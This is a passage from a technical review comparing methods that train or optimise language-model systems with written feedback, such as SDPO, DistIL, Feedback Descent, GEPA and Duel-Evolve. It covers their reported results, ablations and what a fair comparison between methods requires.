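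Showing the self-teacher the student's original attempt made the results worse. The self-teacher stayed closer to what the student had written, and its new answer produced the same output from the environment as the failed attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when it didn't see the attempt. The trained student's choices also became less varied, which makes it less likely to find a different approach.

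### A teacher that changes with its student

The self-teacher shares its weights with the student, so every update to one also changes the other. This could let a weak model improve beyond its first self-teacher, and in these experiments the student did end up more accurate than its first self-teacher. Sharing weights can also amplify errors. When the teacher was unrestricted, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy before step 90 was 36.1%.

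Hübotter and colleagues tried three remedies. A teacher frozen at its initial weights gave a best accuracy of 48.8%. A slowly moving average did slightly better at 49.3%. After each step it replaces the teacher's weights θ′ with

θ′ ← (1 − α)θ′ + αθ

where θ is the student's weights and α is 0.01, so the teacher takes up 1% of the difference at a time. A mixture of the current and initial teachers' predictions reached 50.6%.

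A model also has to be good at using feedback before it can teach itself, because a model that misreads an error message trains itself on the misreading. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was small on Qwen3-0.6B, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model.

### The same questions and new ones

The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 questions for training and evaluation. The training environment ran a random half of each question's tests, and the evaluation ran all of them. This measures whether a model has learned to solve those questions properly, not whether it has become better at programming.

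Adhinarta and colleagues split the questions in half and trained on only one half. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps, four times for each model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training questions with unseen tests | SDPO, new questions | GRPO, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

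As in the original finding, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training questions after 80 steps, but it made all three models worse on new questions. The training questions were only half of a small collection, yet GRPO learned from the same half and improved. After SDPO, the model also had fewer distinct solutions to each training question, which suggests that it had memorised particular programs.

SDPO's early lead did not last on the Qwen models either. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, even on the training questions, and by step 200 Qwen3-8B scored 46.2% on the unseen tests for those questions with GRPO and 44.0% with SDPO. On Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on these questions. The claim that SDPO needs a quarter as many answers is therefore accurate for reaching a certain score on questions it trains on, but it is weak evidence of how the methods compare after longer training.

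The credit-assignment ablation and the feedback table use the same 131 questions, so they also measure how fast a model learns those questions. Learning about programming in general might depend on different features of the method.

The original paper's science experiments used separate training and test questions, but both came from the same subject. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject and tested it on the others. Within the training subject, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on average, though SDPO was ahead in chemistry, at 77.7% against 68.9%. After training on chemistry, average accuracy on the other tasks fell 16.6 points with SDPO and rose 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO training on biology, materials science or physics also lowered accuracy on other tasks, while training on tool use raised it slightly.

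This conflicts with a result in the original paper. Hübotter and colleagues trained models on code, then tested them on instruction-following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The two experiments used different training tasks, tests and numbers of steps, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that how much a model forgets under SDPO depends heavily on what it trains on.

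### Confidence without the answer

In the science experiments, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues saw as a sign of more efficient reasoning. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

A less favourable explanation is that a self-teacher that has seen a correct solution is more confident, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Training passes this confidence on to a student that hasn't seen the solution. This does no harm on easy questions, but on hard ones the student may stop looking for its mistakes.

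Results from long mathematical reasoning support this explanation. *STEPS* (2026) tested more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a related method on two sizes of model. The answers became shorter, the models' choices became more random, and accuracy on validation problems fell. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a more extreme failure on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Its score dropped to zero within 20 steps, although its answers became longer rather than shorter. Both groups were building competing methods and had less reason than SDPO's inventors to make it work, but failures this large are hard to attribute to tuning alone.

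A slowly moving teacher can make the problem worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), updating the teacher with 5% of the student's changes at each step shortened the student's answers more and reduced its accuracy more than keeping the teacher frozen. The likely cause is a feedback loop in which a confident student makes the teacher more confident. For code, the moving teacher had been slightly better than the frozen one, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

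The extra information may also have little effect on the teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues examined On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a similar method in which the teacher is given a reference solution. On one mathematics problem, the teacher assigned very similar probabilities to the student's tokens with and without the solution. OPSD's teacher also used a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, while its student did not. Most of the reported gains came from transferring that mode's behavior to the student. A model trained on rich feedback can therefore improve for a reason that has little to do with the feedback.

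### When a better teacher gives worse advice

Self-distillation assumes that moving towards a better teacher makes the student better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can fail. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the numbers below are one example of it. The last two columns show the student's probabilities after one small step towards the teacher, under SDPO's divergence and under their proposed alternative.

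| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After SDPO's step | After the alternative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 70% | 1% | 67.7% | 68.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 39% | 21.4% | 20.4% |
| Average reward | | 0.450 | 0.605 | 0.448 | 0.453 |

The teacher is much better on average, yet SDPO's step lowers the student's reward. In its idealised form, this step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a power of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The teacher gives the mediocre answer a probability 70 times lower than the student does, so the step's main effect is to move probability away from that answer. Most of it goes to the bad answer, which started out twice as likely as the excellent one.

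The alternative is forward cross-entropy, a loss that increases the student's probability for each token in proportion to the teacher's. A small step moves the student a fixed fraction of the way to the teacher, here 2%, and average reward moves about the same fraction of the way to the teacher's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that such a step raises reward whenever the teacher is better than the student, under some assumptions about what the student can represent and which situations it encounters.

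The flaw affects how the student's reward changes during training more than where it would eventually end up. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could match it exactly, repeated steps of either kind would eventually raise the student's reward to 0.605. But SDPO's teacher changes along with the student, and training stops long before they match.

The second flaw they identify is that SDPO compares student and teacher at each token without accounting for how an early choice leads to later disagreement. Suppose a program's first line picks a data structure that makes every later step awkward. SDPO may penalize the later lines, where the teacher's predictions differ, but it doesn't penalize the first line for leading to them. In their two-step counterexample, training with only the local comparison stays at an average reward of 1/3, while training that includes the later effects reaches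 2/5. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a version that includes these effects and found no measurable gain, so the flaw may matter less in practice than in the example.

The resulting method, DistIL, combines forward cross-entropy with credit for later disagreement. It is named after distributional imitation learning, a variant of the older DAgger algorithm. In DAgger, a learner acts for itself and an expert labels the situations it reaches. DistIL can learn from samples of the teacher's text alone, so the teacher can also be a person or a model whose probabilities are hidden.

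After five hours of training on the four science subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, but that comparison used SDPO's arrangement of the tests and doesn't show how well the method does on new questions. The mathematics results are more informative on this point because the training and test problems came from different collections. Training used 738 problems that a smaller Qwen model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, with the correct solution as feedback. GRPO produced no improvement, as one would expect when no attempt succeeds. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with one model and 1.4 with another.

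### Keeping the reward in the update

The formula for the SDPO advantage contains no reward. Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO's advantages as biased, meaning that their average over many answers need not point towards higher reward. GRPO's advantages are individually noisy but do point towards higher reward on average.

Adhinarta and colleagues work out what a teacher would have to do to avoid the bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, an ideal teacher multiplies the student's probability for every correct answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the factor is e, about 2.7, and the student succeeds 20% of the time, this teacher succeeds 40% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is then the reward times a constant, plus another constant, so distillation and an ordinary policy gradient move the weights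 in the same direction. A real self-teacher also raises the probability of some correct answers more than others because of their style or their resemblance to the solution it has seen. On the Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates were less aligned than GRPO's with the direction that would raise reward on held-out problems, and often pointed away from it.

An obvious remedy is to use both signals. Hübotter and colleagues tried the mixture

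A = λ·A_GRPO + (1 − λ)·A_SDPO

with λ set to 0.9. It did much better than SDPO alone on the smallest model and slightly worse on the larger ones. They inferred that the scalar reward could be harmful when the model was strong, but that judgement also depends on the questions used for training.

Later hybrids switch between the signals. *I-SDPO* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses the self-teacher only for groups whose answers all received the same reward, and GRPO for the rest. In materials science and physics, GRPO handled roughly 90% to 96% of the samples. Methods that used some self-distillation improved faster at first, when groups with no correct answers were common, but the hybrid ended with higher accuracy than SDPO alone.

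*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) presents a hybrid that reduces the weight on distillation during training and applies distillation selectively, depending on the reward-based advantage. The hybrid outperformed GRPO on every benchmark in the main comparison, and the gap appeared within 50 steps. These hybrids suggest that feedback is most useful for helping a model reach its first successes, and that reward is a safer guide once there are successes and failures to compare.

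### Feedback as a request

Luo and colleagues proposed a feedback-conditional policy, which works like a reward-conditioned policy but uses the comment as the label instead of the score. It uses neither a reward nor a teacher. The program collects pairs of answers and comments, places each comment before the question, and trains the model to produce the answer that received that comment. At test time, the user puts a favourable comment before the question.

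In theory, the trained policy follows the rule

π(o | q, c) ∝ π_ref(o | q) · p(c | q, o)

where π_ref is the original model, c is the comment and p is the chance that answer o would receive it. Suppose a model's programs are faulty 50% of the time, correct but long 40% of the time, and correct and compact 10% of the time. The comment "correct and compact" might follow these with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying and rescaling gives 7%, 29% and 64%, so asking for that comment makes the best kind of program more than six times as likely.

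A model can learn from mixed comments without converting them into a score. Luo and colleagues note that a grader might give 0.8 both to an answer that is correct but redundant and to one that is compact but full of typing errors. A model trained on the comments themselves can learn what correct, redundant and compact answers look like from separate examples, then write one that is both correct and compact when asked. In a second stage, the model is given favourable comments, writes answers to match them, and trains on the new comments those answers receive.

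They report that the method matched or surpassed GRPO in pilot experiments. It uses comments less directly than SDPO does, because it doesn't identify which tokens a comment refers to. If a long program gets the comment "one wrong index", the method treats the whole program as an example of how to write programs with one wrong index.

All these methods depend on the comments being right. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models that condition on complete critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Including a reward in the update gives some protection, because it can discourage answers that followed bad advice.

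### Second attempts and predicted critiques

Another group of methods lets the model rewrite its answer after reading the critique, then trains it on the new version. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds this step to GRPO, so the model learns from both the written critiques and the numerical scores. A critique can contain only a verdict that the solution is wrong, that verdict plus the correct final answer, or a line-by-line review of the solution.

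Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, set out to improve the first answer, because users rarely want to write a critique before getting a good one. Their version of self-distillation trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. Its update is

E[ (R(o₂) − b₁) · ∇ log π(o₂ | q) ]

where o₂ is the revised answer, R is its reward and b₁ is the average reward of the first answers. The question q appears without the critique, so the model learns to do without it.

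The choice of baseline affects whether the model learns from the critiques. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight revisions are correct after the critiques. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from excellent feedback. If the baseline is the average reward of the first answers, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. A failed revision would get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the reward filters out critiques that didn't help. In the experiments, the first-answer baseline also worked better than the usual one, and better than imitating the correct revisions.

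The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Like a world model, it predicts the consequence of an action, which in this case is a reviewer's opinion. Every token of a critique provides a training signal, even if no answer earned a reward. Predicting criticism doesn't directly teach the model to avoid it, but the model uses the same weights to predict critiques and to answer questions, and learning to recognise an invalid step helps it solve problems. After training, the model can also criticise and revise its own answers, though the gains from this levelled off after a few rounds.

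The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy of the first answer, without any critique. Two-turn GRPO had the same critiques in its prompts and trained on the rewards for both attempts.

| Task | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
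| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

On two of the three puzzles, two-turn GRPO gained almost nothing from the critiques. Putting feedback in the prompt taught the model to revise, but not to answer better the first time. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, but they are probably a better estimate of what the methods add on unfamiliar problems, because the training and test problems came from different collections.

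Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct, and kept the rest of the self-distillation method unchanged. Accuracy was lower than with full critiques on both the logic puzzles and MATH500. This comparison changes only the feedback, unlike the one between SDPO and GRPO, so it is more direct evidence that the critiques contained useful information beyond whether the answer was correct.

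However, the written feedback came from a model roughly 30 times the size of the learner. A critic that capable can include part of the solution in its feedback, so the learner benefits from the critic's knowledge as well as its diagnosis. This helps when a more capable critic is available, but a developer training the most capable model available would need another source of equally good critiques.

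## Improving prompts, code and molecules by written critique

Training a model on critiques requires access to its weights. A developer who can only use the model through an API can still improve a system built on it by having the model revise a text that the system stores, such as a prompt, a program, or the written formula of a molecule. The model's weights don't change.

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early example. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. TextGrad, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses written criticism in place of a gradient. Suppose a system uses one prompt to write a search query and another to answer the question from the results. A language model criticises the final answer, then works backwards to suggest changes to each prompt.

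### Propose, compare, revise

Lee and colleagues designed Feedback Descent for texts that are easier to judge than to write. It works like this:

1. A language model writes a first version from the task description alone.
2. The model reads the best version so far, along with all earlier feedback, and proposes a new candidate.
3. An evaluator compares the candidate with the best version. It returns a preference and a written reason, which explains why the winner is better and what to improve.
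4. The program adds the reason to its history, whichever version won.
5. If the evaluator preferred the candidate, the candidate becomes the new best version. The loop goes back to step 2 until it runs out of budget or stops improving.

Suppose the text is code that draws a unicorn. A candidate with a beautiful horn and detached legs may lose to the current best drawing. The program discards it but keeps the remarks about its horn and legs in the history, so the next drawing can have the same horn and attached legs.

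The model uses the written reason to choose what to try next, and keeps the new version only if it is preferred to the best one so far. Bad advice in the reason can therefore waste a round, but it can't make the best version worse as long as the preferences are reliable. Feedback Descent differs from TextGrad mainly in keeping a history, whereas TextGrad revises the latest version using only the feedback on that version.

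### A weaker binder with a higher score

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with drug discovery, where chemists look for small molecules that bind strongly to a particular protein. A docking program estimates the strength of the bond as an energy, which is more negative for stronger bonds. The score also takes into account how much a molecule resembles known drugs:

score = −(docking energy) − 10 · (1 − drug-likeness)

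The post compares two candidate molecules for ADRB1, a protein that some heart drugs block. Molecule 2 is metoprolol, one of the most widely prescribed of these drugs.

| Property | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.037 | 4.236 |
| Docking energy | −6.8 | −7.1 |
| Drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.824 | 0.714 |
| Core structure | large ring | benzene ring |
| Basic amines | 0 | 1 |
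| Bonds that can rotate | 1 | 9 |

Molecule 1 gets 6.8 − 1.76, or about 5.04, and molecule 2 gets 7.1 − 2.86, or about 4.24. Molecule 1 scores higher even though it binds less strongly, because its drug-likeness penalty is smaller. A learner that saw only the two scores would have no reason to copy any feature of molecule 2.

Molecule 1 lacks a basic amine, a nitrogen-containing group that can take on a positive charge. Stanford AI Lab gives this as the reason for its weak binding. In metoprolol, the amine forms a bond with a negatively charged part of the protein. A chemist reading the table would probably keep the large ring and add an amine. The lab doesn't give a score for the combined molecule, so the example shows how someone could use a table to choose a change, but not that this change works.

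Some of this benefit comes from separating the score into its two parts. From the docking energy and drug-likeness alone, reported separately as in a vector reward, a reader can tell that molecule 1 needs to bind better. The number of amines is a clue to how it could bind better, but only for a reader who knows what amines do.

In the experiments, a program computed properties like these and added docking results and comparisons with known compounds. The model also received a description of the protein. So the molecule results are evidence about detailed measurements more than about a critic's written comments.

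### Six proteins

Lee and colleagues tested the method on six proteins from DOCKSTRING, a benchmark with docking results for 260,155 molecules. The search started from three simple molecules (acetamide, pentane and benzene) and ran for 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores over the six proteins.

| Method or reference point | Average score |
|---|---|
| TextGrad | 7.888 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for molecules | 8.899 |
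| Graph GA, a genetic algorithm | 9.096 |
| 99.9th percentile of DOCKSTRING | 9.235 |
| GP-BO, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 9.463 |
| Best molecule in DOCKSTRING | 9.892 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.908 |

On all six proteins, Feedback Descent's molecules scored above the 99.9th percentile of the collection, which would place them among its best 260 or so. On three of the proteins, it also beat the collection's best molecule. Stanford AI Lab adds that it needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average. However, a docking score is a computer's estimate, so a molecule that scores well may still bind poorly in a laboratory.

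GP-BO complicates the comparison between rich and scalar feedback. It learns only from scores, like the search that Kulkarni and colleagues used on small adapters, but it passed the 99.9th percentile on five of the six proteins. Its lead over REINVENT is 0.56, larger than Feedback Descent's lead of 0.45 over GP-BO. Much of the gap between REINVENT and Feedback Descent therefore came from how REINVENT used the scores. However, GP-BO has the advantage of working directly on molecular structure, while REINVENT and Feedback Descent work on text. Feedback Descent has the advantage of a language model with some prior knowledge of chemistry.

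TextGrad did badly in this 1,000-step search. Its developers had run it for only about ten steps on similar tasks, and Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result to its lack of a history.

### Removing the reasons

An ablation in the same paper tests how much the detailed feedback contributes. In one version, the feedback indicated only whether the model's newest molecule was better than the previous candidate. Another version gave no feedback and kept the best of many independent proposals. A third ran the full loop but shuffled the feedback, so the model received comments on other molecules.

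| What the model received | Average | ADRB1 | CDK2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 9.908 | 10.623 | 9.803 |
| Preference only | 8.168 | 5.863 | 9.439 |
| No feedback | 8.127 | 6.190 | 8.300 |
| Shuffled feedback | 7.805 | 6.604 | 8.793 |

Without the reasons, the average fell by 1.74 points. The preference alone improved on independent proposals by only 0.04. Shuffled feedback did worse than no feedback, so the content of the comments mattered and the loop by itself did not help.

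The loss varied greatly between proteins. It was 4.76 points on ADRB1, nearly half of the total over the six proteins, and only 0.36 on CDK2. Without ADRB1, the average loss is about 1.1 points.

The ablation also removes more than the reasons. In the full version, the record for each molecule includes its numerical score, and the prompt lists the examples from best to worst. The preference-only version omits these scores along with the chemical properties. No version kept the scores and removed everything else, which is the comparison needed to test the Stanford argument. REINVENT averaged 8.899 using scores, well above the 8.168 for preferences alone, which suggests that some of the 1.74 points came from the scores. The experiment shows that detailed feedback is better than one bit per comparison, but not how much better it is than a numerical score alone.

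Lee and colleagues also shuffled only part of the feedback and concluded that performance declines gracefully, but the scores on ADRB1 did not fall steadily. They were 10.62 with correct feedback, 9.28 with a quarter of it shuffled and 10.21 with half shuffled. More noise should not help, so chance probably has a large effect on individual runs. Lee and colleagues also write that scores with half the feedback shuffled were still above the 99.9th percentile for ADRB1 and another protein, PGR, but the PGR score was 8.92, below the percentile's 9.26.

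A further test checked whether the model followed the feedback it received. A language model compared a new molecule with the real feedback and a scrambled version, then picked the one the molecule reflected more closely. It picked the real feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons.

### Drawings that please a judge

For drawings, the feedback came from GPT-5-mini, acting as a critic. The model wrote code for images of a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a city skyline. Five sets of instructions made the judge favor different styles, such as ink-wash painting, realism or stained glass. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of drawings twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a drawing won only if it was chosen both times.

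The baseline was a drawing by a model that had read the judge's full instructions. Feedback Descent started either from drawings made without those instructions or from the best of the baseline's drawings. When it started from drawings made without the instructions, after five rounds it won every comparison in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and 83% of comparisons in the other. When it started from the baseline's best drawings, it won every comparison in 13 combinations, and its lowest win rate was 50%, for a city skyline in ink wash.

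Reading the rules therefore helped less than getting comments on actual drawings. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a model can judge work better than it can produce it, so it can recognise that a leg is in the wrong place even if it can't draw a good unicorn at the first attempt. However, GPT-5-mini both wrote the comments that guided the revisions and judged the comparisons, so the win rates reflect its judgements, and people might disagree with them.

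### Evolving a prompt

A better prompt can improve a model's answers to many questions, whereas a better drawing or molecule solves only one problem. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is the best-known method for improving prompts through written critique. Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 paper "GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning".

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one as the parent and runs it on a few training examples. A language model analyzes the results for what went wrong and writes a revised prompt, the child. If the child scores higher than its parent on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. When a system uses several prompts in sequence, GEPA revises one at a time.

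GEPA chooses parents using each prompt's separate scores on the validation questions. Suppose prompt A answers only the first of three questions correctly, and prompt B answers only the other two. B has the better average, but GEPA may still use A as a parent because A answers a question that B misses. The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to keeping every prompt that no other prompt beats on all questions. A single average would hide A's strength, so GEPA benefits from per-question scores as well as from written reflection.

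Feedback Descent builds a written comparison of two prompts from their results. It sorts the training examples by which of the two prompts succeeded, and a language model suggests patterns, such as one prompt failing on questions that mention dates. The program then tests each pattern statistically and keeps only those with enough support. The list of remaining patterns goes to the model that writes the next prompt.

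The comparison used four tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, HoVer tests whether it can verify claims, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from another model without revealing private information. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues took all the figures except their own from the GEPA paper.

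| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| Feedback Descent | 60.0 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 62.4 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 10 points on average, with a gap of 19 points on HotpotQA and less than 3 on IFBench. MIPROv2 also beat GRPO, by 4 points, without GEPA's reflection on failures. It uses Bayesian optimisation to select instructions and worked examples for the prompt. Some of GEPA's advantage over GRPO therefore probably comes from changing the prompt instead of the weights, regardless of the kind of feedback used.

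Feedback Descent and GEPA performed about equally. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 67.0% and Feedback Descent 66.6%, and GEPA's small lead came mainly from PUPA, where it did much better. In one version of the Feedback Descent abstract, Lee and colleagues claim that their method outperforms GEPA. In the ICLR 2026 version, they claim only that it matches GEPA, which fits these figures better.

### How far comparisons go

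If written reasons were essential, a search that used only better-or-worse verdicts should make little progress, as in the molecule ablation. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, report the opposite for mathematics. Their method has one language model write many answers to a problem and then compare pairs of them. It turns the verdicts into an estimated quality θ for each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model:

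P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two answers of equal quality each have a 50% chance of winning. If their quality differs by 1, the better answer has a 73% chance. The estimates combine all the comparisons, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method ranks A above C even if it has never compared them directly.

The method also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses most of its comparisons on answers that could still be the best. In each generation, the model reads several good answers, with estimates of their quality, and writes new ones.

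The test used Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, and 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% within 10 generations and eventually reached 94%. This was at least 20 points above the next-best method, Feedback Descent, even though that method uses written reasons. The search had no access to correct answers or to scores from outside the model.

Duel-Evolve reaches this result by converting its comparisons back into one number per answer, so a scalar can guide an effective search. But the model is also given the full reasoning behind the earlier answers and instructed to look for flaws in it and build something better. The experiment removes the critic's comments from the feedback, but the model still writes its own criticism while producing the next answer.

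The result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because Duel-Evolve also produced 12 new answers per generation and kept a large pool, while Feedback Descent builds on a single best version. Picking the best of many independent answers by similar comparisons did much worse on these problems, so selection alone doesn't explain the gain.

On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4%, more than 12 percentage points above both Feedback Descent and GEPA. Besides comparisons, the generator's prompt included the judge's explanations of recent wins and losses, the results of a few public tests, and the model's own notes from earlier attempts. The result is therefore better evidence for combining comparisons with written feedback than for using comparisons alone.

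Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, changed only how such systems select what to keep. In GEPA, they added a language model that compared the outputs of the parent and child prompts on three examples. The child passed if it won at least as many comparisons as its parent. One version, Adaptive Focus, still used validation scores to choose parents, while another, Soft Elo, used chess-style ratings instead.

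Across five model configurations and the same four tasks, Adaptive Focus beat ordinary GEPA in 17 of 20 cases. Soft Elo beat GEPA in 12, tied in one and lost in seven. The test sets had only 30 to 50 examples, so one or two questions could decide some of these cases. The extra comparisons also raised the number of language model calls to 1.7–2.4 times GEPA's.

The title's "reward-free" is too strong for the GEPA experiments. In the appendices, Liu and colleagues say their comparison came after GEPA's existing check, so a child first had to improve its task score. They also kept GEPA's written reflection, so the experiments give little evidence about whether a system can do without reasons.

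In the programming experiments, the final programs were worse in 8 of 10 cases when a language model rated each program separately than when it compared two programs and used no task score. Using the exact score from running the programs beat comparisons alone in 6 of the 10 cases. Comparisons are a good substitute for a score that a language model would have to guess, but a weaker substitute for a measured one.

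These experiments suggest that written reasons help most when they contain information the model can't work out from the candidates. Detailed feedback made a large difference for docking energy, which a small model can't reliably work out by rereading a formula. A verdict may be enough to guide the model in arithmetic, since it can find a slip by rereading the solution.

### What a text can hold

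Text can store a new fact or rule immediately. In Karlekar and colleagues' programming experiment, GEPA's final prompt included a warning that incorrect type hints for lists cause programs to crash. The model can use this warning on its next attempt, whereas a policy gradient might need many failures to discourage the same mistake. A developer can also read the warning and delete it if it is wrong.

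Stanford AI Lab sees changing a prompt instead of a model's weights as an advantage for systems that keep learning. Knowledge in the weights is entangled, so training on something new can damage older abilities. Adding a line to a prompt doesn't change the weights, though a bad line can still make the answers worse.

A prompt developed for one model can also be used with another, which is usually not possible with changes to a model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested four prompts developed on Qwen3-8B on three other model configurations, one of which was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on. The transferred prompt did better than the prompt GEPA had developed for that configuration in 4 of the 12 cases, tied in 1 and did worse in 7. One prompt raised gpt-oss-20b from 58.8% to 83.8% on PUPA, while another gave Gemma-4 only 47.2% on IFBench, compared with 88.9% for the prompt developed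 for it. These results are more mixed than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that transfer between models largely holds.

Transfer between tasks was much worse. A prompt for HoVer scored 4.4% on HotpotQA, where a suitable prompt scored about 80%. Even within one task, a prompt can become too specific. GEPA's prompt for MathBench included the rules of the dice game craps and several formulas for electrical circuits, which help with a few problems but are irrelevant to most. Karlekar and colleagues suspect that the prompt had overfitted to its validation set.

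Text also takes up space in the prompt, and the model has to read it each time. When Karlekar and colleagues reproduced Feedback Descent, they limited its history to 15 earlier solutions to keep the prompt from getting too long. Training has no such limit on how many attempts can influence the weights.

A deeper limit is that instructions only work if the model can follow them. Liu and colleagues left three of their five model configurations out of the mathematics comparison because the scores were zero or too low to be useful, and they acknowledge that better selection can't produce an ability the model lacks. Training can sometimes go further. On very hard programming questions, Hübotter and colleagues found solutions more often by training the model on the feedback than by keeping the feedback in the prompt.

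What the system learns also depends on which text it revises. After 1,000 steps of Feedback Descent, a chemist has a promising molecule for one protein and a record of the search. The model itself has learned no chemistry from these steps, and without the record, it starts its search for the next protein from acetamide, pentane and benzene again.

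## What a fair comparison requires and where richer feedback fails

Feedback Descent found better molecules than REINVENT, but the two methods differ in more than their feedback. Feedback Descent uses a language model trained on text that covers drugs and proteins, while REINVENT is a specialised program for generating molecules. Researchers have to rule out such differences before attributing a gain to richer feedback, and many comparisons fail to rule out some of them.

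### What has to stay the same

A language model given the target's name, ADRB1, may draw on training data about which drugs block it. A fair test of critiques therefore compares the same language model with critiques and with scores alone. Lee and colleagues did not run the scores-only version, but they ran one with no feedback, and its average score was lower than REINVENT's. Knowledge of chemistry alone doesn't explain their result, then, though the model may need that knowledge to use the critiques.

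A fair comparison must also account for what the evaluator knows. Suppose a learner solves 40% of problems, its critic solves 90%, and training on critiques brings the learner to 60%. The critiques may have contained parts of the critic's own solutions. To test this, a researcher can train a second copy of the original learner on the critic's worked solutions, with the same amount of compute. If that copy also reaches 60%, the critiques probably helped only by letting the learner copy a stronger model.

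Counting only attempts leaves out other computation. In Lee and colleagues' drawing experiment, each comparison took at least two calls to the judge, and more if the verdicts disagreed. Hübotter and colleagues gave SDPO and GRPO the same number of training hours on the same hardware, so the comparison includes the time SDPO spends scoring each answer a second time.

The result can also depend on when the comparison stops. The table shows the best accuracy Qwen3-8B had reached on biology questions after one hour and after five.

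| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch of answers | 35.1% | 59.9% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| SDPO, one update per batch | 50.6% | 56.8% |

SDPO was 15.5 points ahead of the usual GRPO after one hour and 3.1 points behind after five. Its early lead seems to come mostly from the update schedule, because GRPO with the same schedule did almost as well after one hour. In chemistry, SDPO was ahead of both versions of GRPO at both times, so the schedule doesn't explain its whole advantage. Agrawal and colleagues also trained SDPO on biology and found that its best-of-16 results fell markedly after about 100 steps.

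### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its feedback contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. One of these gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

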